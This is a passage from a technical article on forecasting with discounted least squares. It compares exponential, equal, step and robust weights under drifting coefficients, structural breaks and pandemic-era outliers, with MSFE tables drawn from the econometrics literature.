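These figures come from the simpler approximation. Compared with separate discounting, the common discount factor doubles the part of the MSFE above 1, adding 0.10. Three quarters of that increase comes from noise in the estimates of the constant coefficients, and the rest from discounting the drifting coefficient too slowly.

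Separate discounting requires the forecaster to know which coefficient drifts and how fast. McCulloch notes that even if the pattern of drift is fixed, the forecaster must estimate k(k+1)/2 variances and covariances for k coefficients, or ten when k = 4. Assuming that the coefficients drift independently reduces the number to k, but McCulloch considers this unnatural. If the coefficient on one predictor changes, the intercept and the coefficients on related predictors would ordinarily change too, in ways that partly offset it. The assumption also makes the results depend on how the forecaster defines the predictors. A regression on a long and a short interest rate can produce the same forecasts as one on the short rate and the gap between them, but independent drift in the first regression means correlated drift in the second.

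A common gain is right for all coefficients only if the covariances of their steps are proportional to those of the estimation errors, so that the coefficients estimated least precisely also drift fastest. McCulloch builds a model on this assumption, adjusted so that it reproduces the best gains for a drifting average in short samples. The assumption leaves only one drift parameter, but there is no economic reason for coefficients to behave this way. For example, a policy change could easily alter a coefficient that had been estimated precisely from past data.

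Schniter compares discounted least squares with a simpler rule, least mean squares, and shows that their relative accuracy depends on the pattern of drift. Least mean squares moves each coefficient by a fixed multiple of the forecast error times the predictor, without adjusting for how much the predictors vary or how they are correlated. Discounted least squares is more accurate if the coefficients on more variable predictors drift less, while least mean squares is more accurate if those coefficients drift more. The two do about equally well if all coefficients drift independently at the same rate. Exponential weights are therefore optimal for a drifting average but not for every regression with drifting coefficients.

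### When the coefficient is constant or returns to a mean

Pesaran and Pick found that estimation noise persists in long samples. This happens because each new quarter reduces the weight on all earlier ones. When coefficients drift, giving old observations more weight would reduce the noise but add more error from outdated coefficients than it removed.

If the coefficient is constant, down-weighting adds noise without reducing bias. At γ = 0.95, this noise is 0.026 per coefficient, so a regression with four coefficients has an MSFE about 10% higher than necessary, even after a century of data. By contrast, if the coefficient follows a random walk, however small its steps, the error from equal weighting grows without limit as the sample lengthens, as Schniter's formulas also show.

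That last result depends on the random walk, which lets a coefficient wander arbitrarily far from its old values. Many economic quantities probably do not. If average growth tends to return to a long-run mean, growth in the distant past still says something about growth today. Suppose that each quarter the average keeps a fraction φ of its distance from the long-run mean and then takes a random step as before. In a long sample, staleness becomes

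2δ² / ((1+φ)(1+γ)(1−φγ))

At φ = 1, this is the random-walk result. When φ is below 1, staleness stays finite even with equal weights, because the forecast settles at the long-run mean.

The table keeps δ = 0.1 and gives the MSFE in a long sample.

| γ | Random walk (φ = 1) | φ = 0.95 | φ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.139 | 1.135 | 1.132 |
| 0.905 | 1.105 | 1.088 | 1.080 |
| 0.95 | 1.128 | 1.080 | 1.063 |
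| 0.99 | 1.508 | 1.092 | 1.054 |
| 1 (equal weights) | no limit | 1.103 | 1.053 |

When 5% of the gap closes each quarter, the best γ rises from 0.905 to about 0.95, and discounting too much becomes a worse mistake than discounting too little. When 10% closes, equal weights beat every discount factor, even though the average still moves in steps of the same size. A forecaster who measured only the size of the steps would choose γ = 0.905 in all three cases.

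Exponential weights are also no longer the best. With φ = 0.95, a forecaster who knows φ and the long-run mean can reach an MSFE of 1.065, compared with 1.080 for the best exponential weights. The better forecast puts a total weight of less than one on recent data and the rest on the long-run mean. Discounted least squares cannot do this because its weights always add up to one.

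## What exponential weights do after a sudden break

Exponential weights are close to ideal when an average drifts, but not when it jumps. They give an observation from two quarters ago more weight than one from five quarters ago, even if both come from the same regime (the stretch of time between two breaks). How much this increases forecast error depends on the size of the break, the time since it happened and the discount factor.

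### One break in the average

Take the intercept-only regression again, with T quarters of data. Average growth changed once, by s standard deviations of the error, and the newest n quarters come from after the change. The older observations have ages n to T − 1. Adding up their shares gives the fraction of the total weight on pre-break data:

P = (γ^n − γ^T) / (1 − γ^T)

Each of these observations is off by s, so the forecast has a bias of sP. The noise is one divided by the effective sample size, as it would be without a break. Together they give

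MSFE = 1 + s²P² + [(1−γ)/(1+γ)] × [(1+γ^T)/(1−γ^T)]

Pesaran and Pick derive this result too, but their printed formula has γ^(n+1) where γ^n should be, which leaves the newest pre-break observation out of the sum.

In a long sample, P is close to γ^n, so the bias halves with every half-life after the break. At γ = 0.95, the forecast takes more than three years to move halfway to the new average. The table gives the MSFE for 100 quarters of data and a break ten quarters before the end.

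| Weights | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.061 | 1.213 | 1.820 | 4.250 |
| γ = 0.99 | 1.056 | 1.191 | 1.732 | 3.895 |
| γ = 0.95 | 1.048 | 1.115 | 1.382 | 2.448 |
| γ = 0.90 | 1.060 | 1.083 | 1.174 | 1.539 |
| γ = 0.80 | 1.112 | 1.114 | 1.123 | 1.157 |
| Post-break data only | 1.100 | 1.100 | 1.100 | 1.100 |
| Best possible | 1.042 | 1.072 | 1.091 | 1.098 |

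For a break of one standard deviation, γ = 0.95 removes more than half of the loss from equal weights, but 60% of the weight is still on pre-break data. The best discount factor is about 0.83, with an MSFE of 1.117. Using only post-break data gives 1.100, so no exponential weights do as well as dropping the old data. For the two smaller breaks, some exponential weights do better than dropping it. At s = 0.5, γ = 0.90 gives 1.083, and the forecaster doesn't need to know when the break happened.

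The ranking also changes as time passes. The next table keeps s = 1 and 90 pre-break quarters, and lets post-break data accumulate.

| Quarters since break | Equal | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.80 | Post-break only | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.989 | 1.928 | 1.751 | 2.000 | 1.503 |
| 5 | 1.908 | 1.622 | 1.218 | 1.200 | 1.167 |
| 10 | 1.820 | 1.382 | 1.123 | 1.100 | 1.091 |
| 20 | 1.679 | 1.153 | 1.111 | 1.050 | 1.048 |
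| 40 | 1.487 | 1.042 | 1.111 | 1.025 | 1.024 |

At γ = 0.80, the forecast adapts within two or three years, but its noise never falls below 0.111. The forecast at γ = 0.95 takes about six years to become more accurate than the one at γ = 0.80. A forecaster with a single fixed discount factor has to accept either a slow recovery after a break or unnecessary noise in the calm years that follow.

### The best weights when the break is known

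Suppose the forecaster knows the date and size of the break, and puts a total weight of a on the N pre-break observations and 1 − a on the n post-break observations. The pre-break observations all carry the same bias, so dividing a differently among them changes only the noise, which is smallest when their weights are equal. The same holds for the post-break observations, so the best weights are constant within each regime, with a step at the break. Exponential weights with γ = 0.80 instead give the newest quarter 20% of the weight and the oldest of the ten post-break quarters 2.7%, though both are equally informative.

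What remains is to choose a. The part of the MSFE above 1 is

a² (s² + 1/N) + (1−a)² / n

and it is smallest at

a = (1/n) / (1/n + s² + 1/N)

With 90 quarters before the break (N = 90), 10 after it (n = 10) and a shift in the mean of one standard deviation of the noise (s = 1), the optimal weight on all the pre-break quarters together is 9% (a = 0.09). Each pre-break quarter gets 0.1% of the weight and each post-break quarter gets 9.1%. Pesaran and colleagues derive the same weights and show that the minimum mean squared forecast error, in units of the noise variance, is 1 plus the weight on a single post-break observation, which here is 1.091. If the shift is half as large (s = 0.5), the optimal pre-break total rises to 28%.

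Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, argued for keeping some pre-break data. They used a simpler tool, an estimation window whose starting date the forecaster can choose, and showed that the best window often starts before the break. It includes more pre-break data if the break is small or recent, or if the errors became more volatile at the break. In the example with ten post-break quarters, the best window is 11 quarters long at s = 1, 13 at s = 0.5 and 50 at s = 0.25.

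Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, objected that such a window gives full weight to the observations inside it and none to those just outside, even when both come from the same regime and carry the same bias. They proposed step weights instead, with one weight per regime. The gain is modest. At s = 0.5, the MSFE is 1.090 with the best window and 1.072 with the best step weights.

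Averaging the full-sample forecast with the post-break forecast also produces step weights. In the example with s = 1, giving the full-sample forecast a weight of 0.1 and the post-break forecast 0.9 produces the best weights. University of Kansas' *New estimation method achieves optimal forecasts when market experiences structural breaks* (2022) describes an estimator of this type by Tae-Hwy Lee, Shahnaz Parsaeian and Aman Ullah. Parsaeian's example is the Covid-19 shock, after which forecasters had very few new observations. She says that the combination does at least as well as post-break data alone. That is certain when the forecaster knows the size of the break, but a bad guess can make the combination do worse. Using the weights for s = 0.25 when s is really 1 gives an MSFE of 1.353, compared with 1.100 from post-break data alone.

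With several predictors, the best weights depend on how much the break changes the forecast at the predictors' current values. Suppose that in the yield-curve regression the intercept rose by 1 and the slope coefficient fell by 0.5. If the yield-curve slope is now 2 percentage points, the two changes cancel and old data give an unbiased forecast, so equal weights are best. If the slope is zero, the forecast changes by one point and old data should get little weight. The best weights can therefore differ from one quarter to the next, even without a new break. The formulas of Pesaran and colleagues reflect this for large samples with predictors that do not depend on past errors.

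### Why an older regime can deserve more weight

With two breaks, the newest regime need not get the highest weight per observation. In an example from Pesaran and colleagues, the average was half a standard deviation below its present level for 30 quarters, 1.5 standard deviations above it for the next 30, and at its present level for the last 40. The best weights are as follows.

| Regime | Gap to present average | Weight per quarter | Total weight |
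|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest 30 quarters | −0.5 | 1.36% | 41% |
| Middle 30 quarters | +1.5 | 0.46% | 14% |
| Newest 40 quarters | 0 | 1.13% | 45% |

The oldest data lower the forecast by 0.204 and the middle data raise it by 0.208, so the biases almost cancel. The forecaster can therefore use 100 observations with almost no bias, and the MSFE is 1.011. Using only the last 40 quarters gives 1.025, and exponential weights with γ = 0.95 give 1.046.

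Some of the best weights can be negative. If the average fell in two equal steps, from 2 to 1 and then to its present level of 0, an observation from the oldest regime gets a weight of about −0.4%. This negative weight offsets the upward bias from the middle regime.

Exponential weights cannot do either of these things, because they are always positive and always fall with age. But the cancellation depends on knowing the gaps between the averages. If the oldest average had equaled the present one, the weights in the table would give an MSFE of 1.055, and the excess over 1 would be more than twice that from using only post-break data. Estimates of break sizes are rarely precise enough to make this strategy safe.

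### When nobody knows the date

Pesaran and colleagues drop the assumption that the forecaster knows the break, and average the best weights over all the dates on which it could have happened. They call the result robust optimal weights. The derivation starts from the fact that, with a long pre-break sample, the best weight on a single pre-break observation is close to zero. If the break came right after quarter j, the best weights are then roughly 1/(T−j) for each later quarter and zero for the rest. A quarter t gets positive weight only if the break came before it. If all dates are equally likely, its average weight is

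w_t ≈ (1/T) Σ_{j<t} 1/(T−j) ≈ −log(1 − t/T) / T

The logarithm is infinite for the newest quarter, so Pesaran and colleagues give that quarter the same weight as the one before it. They then rescale all the weights to sum to one. Averaging forecasts over estimation windows of every length gives nearly the same weights.

The formula no longer includes the size of the break. Uncertainty about the size affects the weights by an amount that shrinks with the square of the sample length, while the effect of uncertainty about the date shrinks only in proportion to the length. In a long sample, getting the date right therefore matters more than getting the size right. In a short sample with a small break, the approximation is less accurate, because the pre-break weight is no longer close to zero.

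With 100 quarters, the robust weights give 4.5% to the newest quarter, 2.3% to one ten quarters old and 0.7% to one 50 quarters old. Exponential weights with γ = 0.95 give 5.0%, 3.0% and 0.4%. The robust weights decline fast at first and then slowly, so they leave more weight on very old data than the exponential weights do.

For one break of size s at an unknown date, the weights with the lowest average MSFE are exponential, and they differ from the average of the best weights. The chance that the break fell in any given quarter is about 1/T, so the expected squared change per quarter is s²/T. Since there is only one break, the product of the changes in any two different quarters is zero. The calculation for a drifting average used only the variance of the steps and their lack of correlation, so it applies here with δ = s/√T. For s = 1 and T = 100, δ is 0.1 and the best γ is about 0.905.

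The table gives the MSFE for 100 quarters of data, averaged over all 99 possible break dates.

| Weights | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.093 | 1.342 | 2.337 |
| Robust | 1.051 | 1.147 | 1.529 |
| γ = 0.95 | 1.049 | 1.118 | 1.395 |
| γ = 0.90 | 1.063 | 1.096 | 1.225 |

The robust weights are easier to use because the forecaster doesn't have to choose a discount factor. But exponential weights with γ = 0.95 do slightly better for the small break and clearly better for the larger ones. Exponential weights are therefore a good choice for a forecaster who has no idea when the break happened, even though they are wrong for any particular break.

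The same argument covers repeated breaks. If a break of size s happens with probability p each quarter and is as likely to go up as down, δ is s√p. A break of one standard deviation every ten years on average gives δ = 0.16 and a best γ of about 0.85. Eklund and colleagues prove that in long samples exponential weights have a lower MSFE than equal weights if breaks accumulate in this way, but a higher one if each break moves the average to a new random value around a fixed long-run mean.

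### Simulations with estimated breaks

To use step weights in practice, a forecaster has to estimate the break first. Pesaran and colleagues tested how much this matters on 10,000 artificial samples for each combination of sample length, break date and break size. They estimated the break with the standard Bai–Perron procedure, which picks the date that best splits the sample in two. For exponential weights, they estimated γ separately in each sample. The table gives relative MSFEs for samples of 100 observations with a break ten observations before the end.

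| Method | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights, known break | 0.875 | 0.592 | 0.257 |
| Best weights, estimated break | 1.014 | 0.737 | 0.263 |
| Post-break data, estimated date | 1.030 | 0.747 | 0.262 |
| Robust weights, all dates | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.662 |
| Robust weights, dates 75 to 98 only | 0.884 | 0.619 | 0.316 |
| Exponential weights, estimated γ | 0.984 | 0.847 | 0.337 |

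The procedure finds large breaks reliably, and its forecasts are then almost as good as with a known break. When the break is small, relying on the estimated break is worse than ignoring it. Pesaran and Pick found a similar turning point in simulations that compared post-break forecasts with forecasts averaged over estimation windows. With a break ten observations old, the MSFE of the post-break forecasts was 0.12 higher at s = 0.75 and 0.24 lower at s = 1.

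The robust weights limited to dates 75 to 98 are the best feasible method for the two smaller breaks, but they rely on knowing that the break is in the last quarter of the sample, which real forecasters seldom know. Without that information, the robust weights still improve on equal weights at every break size, but they recover much less of the loss from a large break.

Exponential weights look mediocre here at s = 0.5 and s = 1, mainly because of how γ was chosen. With γ fixed at 0.90, the formula for a single break gives relative MSFEs of 0.893, 0.645 and 0.362 in the same three cases, much better than the results with estimated γ for the two smaller breaks. One moderate break in 100 observations probably has too little effect on the estimate of γ to move it far from 1. The comparison favors heavy discounting, since every sample contains a recent break. In a sample without one, γ = 0.90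 would raise the MSFE by 4%.

Methods that require estimation do better with more data. With 200 observations and a break 20 observations before the end of the sample, the relative MSFE at s = 1 falls to 0.621 for post-break data and 0.727 for exponential weights with an estimated γ.

Results for actual GDP growth agree with the simulations for small breaks. In the yield-curve forecasts for nine countries from 1994 to 2009, the relative MSFE one quarter ahead, weighted by the size of each economy, was 0.895 with robust weights and 1.111 with post-break data. But from 2001 to 2006, robust weights did 7% to 32% worse than equal weights at horizons of two to four quarters.

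### Watching for a break or discounting all the time

Forecasters could also keep all their data and react only when a test signals a break. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, compared this strategy, called monitoring, with discounting past data throughout. Their test adds up the standardized one-step forecast errors and signals a break when the total crosses a boundary. The boundary accounts for repeating the test every period, which would otherwise eventually produce a false alarm.

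The forecaster treats the date of an alarm as the date of the break. For the next five periods, the forecast still comes from the full sample, because there are too few observations since the alarm to estimate a new model. Then the weight on a model estimated only from post-alarm data rises step by step until the forecast comes entirely from that model.

The main experiment used 500 replications of a first-order autoregression, in which each value depends on the one before it. Monitoring started at observation 100, the break came at 110 and the forecasts ended at 150. Eklund and colleagues report ratios of root MSFEs. The table shows the squares of these ratios, which are relative MSFEs, for the case where the intercept starts at 0 and the autoregressive coefficient is 0.

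| Method | No break | Jump to 0.4 | Jump to 0.8 | Jump to 1.2 | Jump to 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, 20-period transition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| γ = 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Average of γ = 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 | 1.56 | 1.35 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Rolling window of 20 | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Rolling window of 60 | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

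Monitoring does not increase forecast error when there is no break, but it reduces error only slightly when there is one. Discounting with γ = 0.95 increases error by 8% without a break and reduces it by 24% after a jump to 0.8, compared with a 2% reduction from monitoring. Heavier discounting does no better than γ = 0.95 even after the largest jump, and it increases error greatly when there is no break. Its effective sample size of 19 or less makes estimates of the model's two coefficients too noisy.

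Monitoring's weak result is partly due to how Eklund and colleagues set it up. The forecaster ignores the delay between the break and the alarm, so data from that interval never enter the post-break model. The transition to that model is also slow. In a second version it takes 60 periods, but the experiment ends 40 periods after the break, before the transition can finish. The saving after a jump to 1.6 then falls from 17% to 10%. A faster switch might do better after large breaks, but it would make forecasts noisier after a false alarm.

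Eklund and colleagues then applied the methods to first-order autoregressions for 94 UK series. From 1992 to 1999, monitoring with a 40-quarter transition lowered the root MSFE by 2% on average, and γ = 0.95 lowered it by 7.5%. From 2000 to 2008, the average reductions were 3% and 9%. Monitoring was safer for individual series, raising the root MSFE by at most 5%, compared with as much as 35% for γ = 0.95.

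Neither strategy helped much in the United States, where a break test on the full data found breaks in only six of 97 series, compared with 33 in the UK. Over three periods between 1975 and 2008, the average change in the root MSFE ranged from −1% to +1% with monitoring and from −2% to +4% with γ = 0.95. The average of the three heavier discount factors raised the root MSFE by 14% to 31%.

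## When recent observations are the noisiest

Exponential weights give the most weight to the newest observation because the coefficient at that time is likely to be closest to today's. They do not account for how noisy the observation is. If the errors have recently become more volatile, the newest data may be the least reliable evidence about the coefficient, yet discounted least squares still weights them most heavily.

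Suppose average growth is constant and only the error variance changes, from σ₁² to σ₂². Old data then cause no bias, so the forecaster only has to minimize the estimation variance. This is the sum, over all observations, of the squared weight times the error variance. It is smallest when each weight is proportional to one divided by the observation's error variance, which gives

(weight on a pre-break observation) / (weight on a post-break observation) = σ₂² / σ₁²

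Pesaran and colleagues derive the same ratio. If the variance quadruples, each old observation should get four times the weight of a new one. Weights with γ = 0.95 instead give the newest quarter four times the weight of one 27 quarters older.

The table covers 100 quarters of data in which the error variance quadrupled ten quarters ago. It gives the estimation variance as a multiple of the error variance before the increase.

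| Weights | Total weight on the ten noisy quarters | Estimation variance |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 2.7% | 0.011 |
| Equal | 10% | 0.013 |
| γ = 0.99 | 15% | 0.018 |
| γ = 0.95 | 40% | 0.076 |

While volatility stays high, the loss is small. The next quarter's error has a variance of 4, so an estimation variance of 0.076 adds only 2% to the MSFE. The loss is greatest just after volatility returns to normal, when the same estimation variance adds 7.6%, compared with 1.1% for the best weights.

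When volatility falls, as it did for US output growth in the 1980s, recent data deserve more weight even if no coefficient has changed. Suppose the error variance fell by 75% halfway through a sample of 100 quarters. The estimation variance is then 0.025 times the new error variance with equal weights, and 0.018 times with γ = 0.98. So an improvement in forecasts from discounting doesn't prove that coefficients have changed.

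### When the coefficient changes too

Turbulent periods can also change the relationship itself. With the break size s measured in post-break standard deviations and N pre-break observations, the formulas of Pesaran and colleagues give

(weight on a post-break observation) / (weight on a pre-break observation) = σ₁²/σ₂² + N s²

An old observation should get more weight than a new one only if this is below 1. If the variance quadruples and there are 90 pre-break quarters, s must be below 0.09, or 0.18 of the old standard deviation. A forecaster with ten post-break quarters could not detect a change that small, because the standard error of the ten-quarter average is 0.63 of the old standard deviation. In long samples, even a small change in the coefficient therefore affects the weights more than a large change in the variance.

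Giving recent data less weight makes the most sense when the turbulence is brief and the forecaster has reason to think the old relationship survived it. *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* (Schorfheide and Song, 2021) describes this choice for 2020. If Covid-19 was an unusually large shock to an otherwise unchanged economy, its extreme observations only distort the estimates, but if it changed how the economy works, forecasters should keep the new data and perhaps discount the old.

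### The second quarter of 2020

In official data as of August 2021, US GDP fell by 1.3% in the first quarter of 2020 and by 9.4% in the second (not annualized). Schorfheide and Song put the first fall at about 1.5 times the historical standard deviation of quarterly growth, so the second was about 11 times that standard deviation. If normal growth is 0.6% per quarter, growth in the second quarter was 10 percentage points below normal.

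The next table shows how the second quarter of 2020 alone affects an intercept-only forecast. The sample has 100 quarters when that quarter is the newest, and it grows as later quarters are added.

| Time since the quarter | Equal weight | Effect on forecast | Weight at γ = 0.95 | Effect on forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 1.0% | −0.10 points | 5.0% | −0.50 points |
| 1 year | 1.0% | −0.10 points | 4.1% | −0.41 points |
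| 2 years | 0.9% | −0.09 points | 3.3% | −0.33 points |
| 3 years | 0.9% | −0.09 points | 2.7% | −0.27 points |

At γ = 0.95, the quarter still has three times as much weight after three years as it would under equal weights, and its weight does not fall below the equal weight until the end of 2029.

The rebound offset most of the earlier fall's effect on an intercept. GDP rose by more than 7% in the third quarter, and once that quarter enters the sample, the combined effect at γ = 0.95 is only about −0.13 points.

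In a regression with predictors, the fall and the rebound need not cancel. An autoregression might predict growth, measured as a deviation from normal, from its value in the previous quarter. For the third quarter of 2020, the predictor is −10 and the outcome is about +7, a ratio of −0.7. Observations count in proportion to the square of their predictor, so this one would have 57% of the total influence under equal weights and 87% at γ = 0.95 if all other quarters were ordinary. A coefficient that had been 0.3 would drop to about −0.3 under equal weights and −0.6 with discounting. Discounting makes the distortion worse because it reduces the weight of the ordinary quarters that offset the extreme one.

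### Scaling down or dropping the pandemic

Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, proposed giving the pandemic months less weight when estimating a vector autoregression (VAR), a model that predicts several variables from past values of all of them. They multiply the standard deviation of the model's errors by a factor s_t, which equals 1 before March 2020. March, April and May 2020 each have their own factor, and after May the excess over 1 shrinks by a constant proportion each month. Dividing each month's data by s_t makes the error variance constant again, so ordinary estimation methods work. This gives each squared error a weight of 1/s_t².

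Lenza and Primiceri estimate the factors together with the rest of the model. In their monthly US model of employment, unemployment, consumption and prices, with data from December 1988 to May 2020, the most likely values were about 17 for March 2020, 70 for April and 20 for May. April therefore had roughly 1/4,900 (1/70²) of the weight of an ordinary month. The estimated responses to an unemployment shock were very similar to those from a model that left out all three months, but they became explosive when the pandemic data had full weight.

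They use one factor for all variables, which they describe as an approximation. The procedure is simpler than most models of changing volatility because the forecaster knows when the turbulence began. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap*, a 2025 study, adapts the procedure to quarterly data, though its aim is to measure spare capacity rather than compare forecasts.

Schorfheide and Song took a simpler approach and left the pandemic out of the estimation. Their VAR combines eight monthly and three quarterly US series from 1964 onwards. From April 2020 to August 2021, they published monthly forecasts from a model estimated on data up to January 2020. In April 2020, the model predicted that GDP would fall by 2.8% in the second quarter, far less than the actual 9.4%. By May, the forecast started from the very weak April data, and the model predicted that GDP would stay 15% to 20% below its pre-pandemic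 level until the end of 2021. GDP was back at that level well before then.

A VAR projects forward from the latest values, so extreme data affect its forecast even when they are excluded from the estimation. Including them in the estimation made the May forecast even worse. The median forecast for GDP at the end of 2020 was more than 40% below the pre-pandemic level with them included, compared with about 20% below when the estimation sample ended in January.

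From July 2020, the forecasts were about as accurate as the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Schorfheide and Song base this comparison on plots, because seventeen monthly forecasts were too few for summary statistics. They recommend dropping the data from March to June 2020 and using the data from July onwards. By January 2021, including or excluding the pandemic data made little difference to their median forecasts, though the choice still affected the width of the forecast intervals.

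The two teams disagree mainly about uncertainty. Lenza and Primiceri warned in 2020 that dropping the pandemic data "vastly underestimates uncertainty", which they softened to "may underestimate" in the 2022 published version. Schorfheide and Song found that the scaling method's median forecasts in 2021 were similar to theirs, but its intervals were unreasonably wide because the estimated volatility declined too slowly. However, their own July 2020 forecast supports Lenza and Primiceri's warning. Its intervals were based only on pre-pandemic volatility, and unemployment then fell faster than the 90% interval allowed.

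*Pandemic Priors* offers a compromise between keeping and dropping pandemic data. It adds a separate variable for each pandemic month, and the forecaster chooses how much of that month's movement the variable can absorb. Letting it absorb everything is equivalent to dropping the month. In an empirical example, the best setting removed most, but not all, of the pandemic's influence.

### Letting the model find the outliers

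Both scaling and dropping require the forecaster to say when the turbulence began. A stochastic volatility model instead estimates an error variance for every period and gives noisier periods less weight. In the standard version, the logarithm of each variance follows a random walk, so the model treats any jump in volatility as permanent.

Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, added temporary jumps in volatility. Their model multiplies each variable's standard deviation by an outlier factor, which is 1 in most months but has a small probability of taking a value between 2 and 20 for that month only. Their preferred version also allows more frequent, milder outliers. They applied the model to 16 monthly US series from 1959 to March 2021.

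For payroll employment, the standard model's estimate of volatility rose from below 10 to nearly 60 in April 2020 and was still near 20 in September. The preferred model's estimate of total volatility was higher, about 90 in April, but it attributed most of this to a temporary outlier. The lasting part peaked at about 12, so the preferred model's forecast intervals were much narrower.

With data up to April, the constant-variance model predicted payroll growth of −136% for May, expressed as an annualized log change, which can fall below −100%. The standard volatility model predicted −17.8% and the preferred model −20.1%. Payrolls actually rose in May, so all three models got the direction wrong, but the constant-variance model had by far the largest error. The small difference between the other two suggests that allowing the variance to change accounted for most of the improvement in point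 forecasts, while the outlier factors mainly improved the intervals.

Forecasts over a longer period, from 1975 to 2017, gave consistent results. Allowing for outliers in the standard volatility model hardly changed the accuracy of point forecasts, but it improved a score for the whole forecast distribution by 2% to 6% at a one-year horizon and by up to 15% at two years. The gains were largest for real personal income, which had frequent outliers long before the pandemic.

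Carriero and colleagues also tested a version that treats extreme values as missing, both in estimation and at the forecast's starting point. It gave reasonable median forecasts but mostly narrow intervals, because it does not allow for further outliers. It fitted the pandemic year much worse than the models that estimate outliers.

These models kept the coefficients constant. Carriero and colleagues re-estimated the models each month from January 2020 to early 2021, and most coefficient estimates changed little when the models allowed the variance to change. This supports treating the early pandemic as noise, although they considered the period too short for a formal test of stability.

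### Updating rules that limit large errors

Another remedy is to change the recursion. Under constant-gain updating, an error eleven times the usual size moves an intercept eleven times as far. This makes sense if errors are normally distributed, because such an error is then almost impossible unless the average has changed. Extreme errors are much more likely under a Student-t distribution, so they are weaker evidence of such a change.

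A score-driven rule moves the coefficient in the direction that most quickly raises the likelihood of the newest observation. Let e be the forecast error divided by its usual size. The step is proportional to e if the errors are normal, and to 6e/(5 + e²) if they follow a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom.

| Forecast error, e | Step with normal errors | Step with Student-t errors |
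|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 11.00 | 0.52 |

The error of eleven moves the estimate about half as far as an ordinary error. The forecaster does not need to identify the pandemic in advance, but the rule also reacts slowly to a large, genuine break. If average growth changes by three standard deviations, the estimate's first adjustment is less than half as large as it would be under normal errors.

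*Adaptive models and heavy tails with an application to inflation forecasting* (Delle Monache and Petrella, 2016) applies this approach to autoregressions whose coefficients and volatility both change over time. Allowing for heavy tails significantly improved the fit and the forecasts for US consumer price inflation, and was crucial for realistic forecast distributions. Results were similar for other inflation measures and the other G7 countries. The paper predates the pandemic, so it does not show how the rule would have performed in 2020.

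### Adding a discount factor

All four remedies can work with a discount factor. The updating rule of Delle Monache and Petrella already does, since their framework includes forgetting-factor methods as special cases. To combine discounting with scaling, the forecaster multiplies the two weights and minimizes

Σ γ^(T−t) (y_t − b x_t)² / s_t²

The recursion divides the new terms x² and xy by s_t² before adding them to R and C. When the second quarter of 2020 is the newest quarter, a factor of 11 reduces its weight in the intercept-only forecast from 5.0% to 0.04%, so it lowers the forecast by 0.004 points instead of 0.50. If the forecaster estimates a separate factor for each quarter in a single regression, the factors must be at least 1. Otherwise the estimation could fit one quarter exactly and give it almost unlimited weight.

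Dropping a quarter is equivalent to setting s_t to infinity. The coefficient then does not change, but R still shrinks by the factor γ. In an autoregression, dropping only the second quarter of 2020 would leave the most damaging observation in the sample, because the extreme second-quarter value is the predictor for the third quarter. The forecaster has to drop every observation that includes this value, as outcome or predictor, or replace the value with an estimate, as Schorfheide and Song's model does.

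The variances from a stochastic volatility model can also serve as s_t². Because those variances depend on the coefficients, estimating both together is more coherent than estimating them separately. Carriero and colleagues note that their outlier treatment could be added to VARs with changing coefficients, but they did not test this.

If higher volatility lasts, the discount factor should also change. Suppose average growth drifts with δ = 0.1, so the best γ is 0.905. If the error's standard deviation doubles while the drift stays the same, δ falls to 0.05 and the best γ eventually rises to 0.951. Scaling by s_t² corrects the relative weights of calm and noisy quarters, but a fixed γ would still discount the past too fast.

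## Choosing one discount factor from the data

The best discount factor, γ, depends on how fast coefficients drift relative to the noise, and a forecaster observes neither directly. The forecaster can adopt a value that others have used or estimate γ from the data. Estimating γ fits it to the series at hand but adds estimation error, which can raise forecast error by more than discounting reduces it when drift is slow.

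### Taking a conventional value

A forecaster can fix γ before looking at the data, usually at 0.95 or 0.99, and never change it. *Forecasting inflation using constant gain least squares* tests this on autoregressions for inflation in Australia, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. A gain of 0.05 (γ = 0.95) generally beat ordinary least squares and reliably lowered the root MSFE at longer horizons.

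Clark and McCracken obtained a much less favorable result in *Forecasting with Small Macroeconomic VARs in the Presence of Instabilities* (2007). They forecast US output, inflation and short-term interest rates with 18 three-variable VARs, applying 86 methods to each and using only data available at the time of each forecast. Model averaging and Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls coefficients towards preset values, consistently ranked among the best methods, and discounted least squares and 60-quarter rolling windows among the worst. The discount factor was 0.99 in the output equation and 0.95 in the inflation and interest rate equations, roughly as Branch and Evans (2005) suggested.

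The number of coefficients probably explains much of this. A three-variable VAR with four lags has 13 coefficients in each equation, counting the intercept. If all of them are constant, the estimation noise under Schniter's formula is 0.48 of the error variance at γ = 0.95, compared with about 0.15 for equal weights on 100 quarters. Discounting would have to remove a lot of bias to make up the difference. An autoregression with three coefficients has noise of only 0.08 at the same γ. In the output equation, γ = 0.99 adds little noise, but with 100 quarters of data it also removes little bias.

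### Estimating γ from a moving average

For a regression with only an intercept, the changes in the series follow a first-order moving average with parameter γ under the drifting-average model, so γ can be estimated directly in three steps.

1. Compute the change in the series, y_t − y_{t−1}, for every quarter.
2. Fit ξ_t − γξ_{t−1} to the changes, usually by maximum likelihood.
3. Forecast the original series with exponential weights, using the estimated γ.

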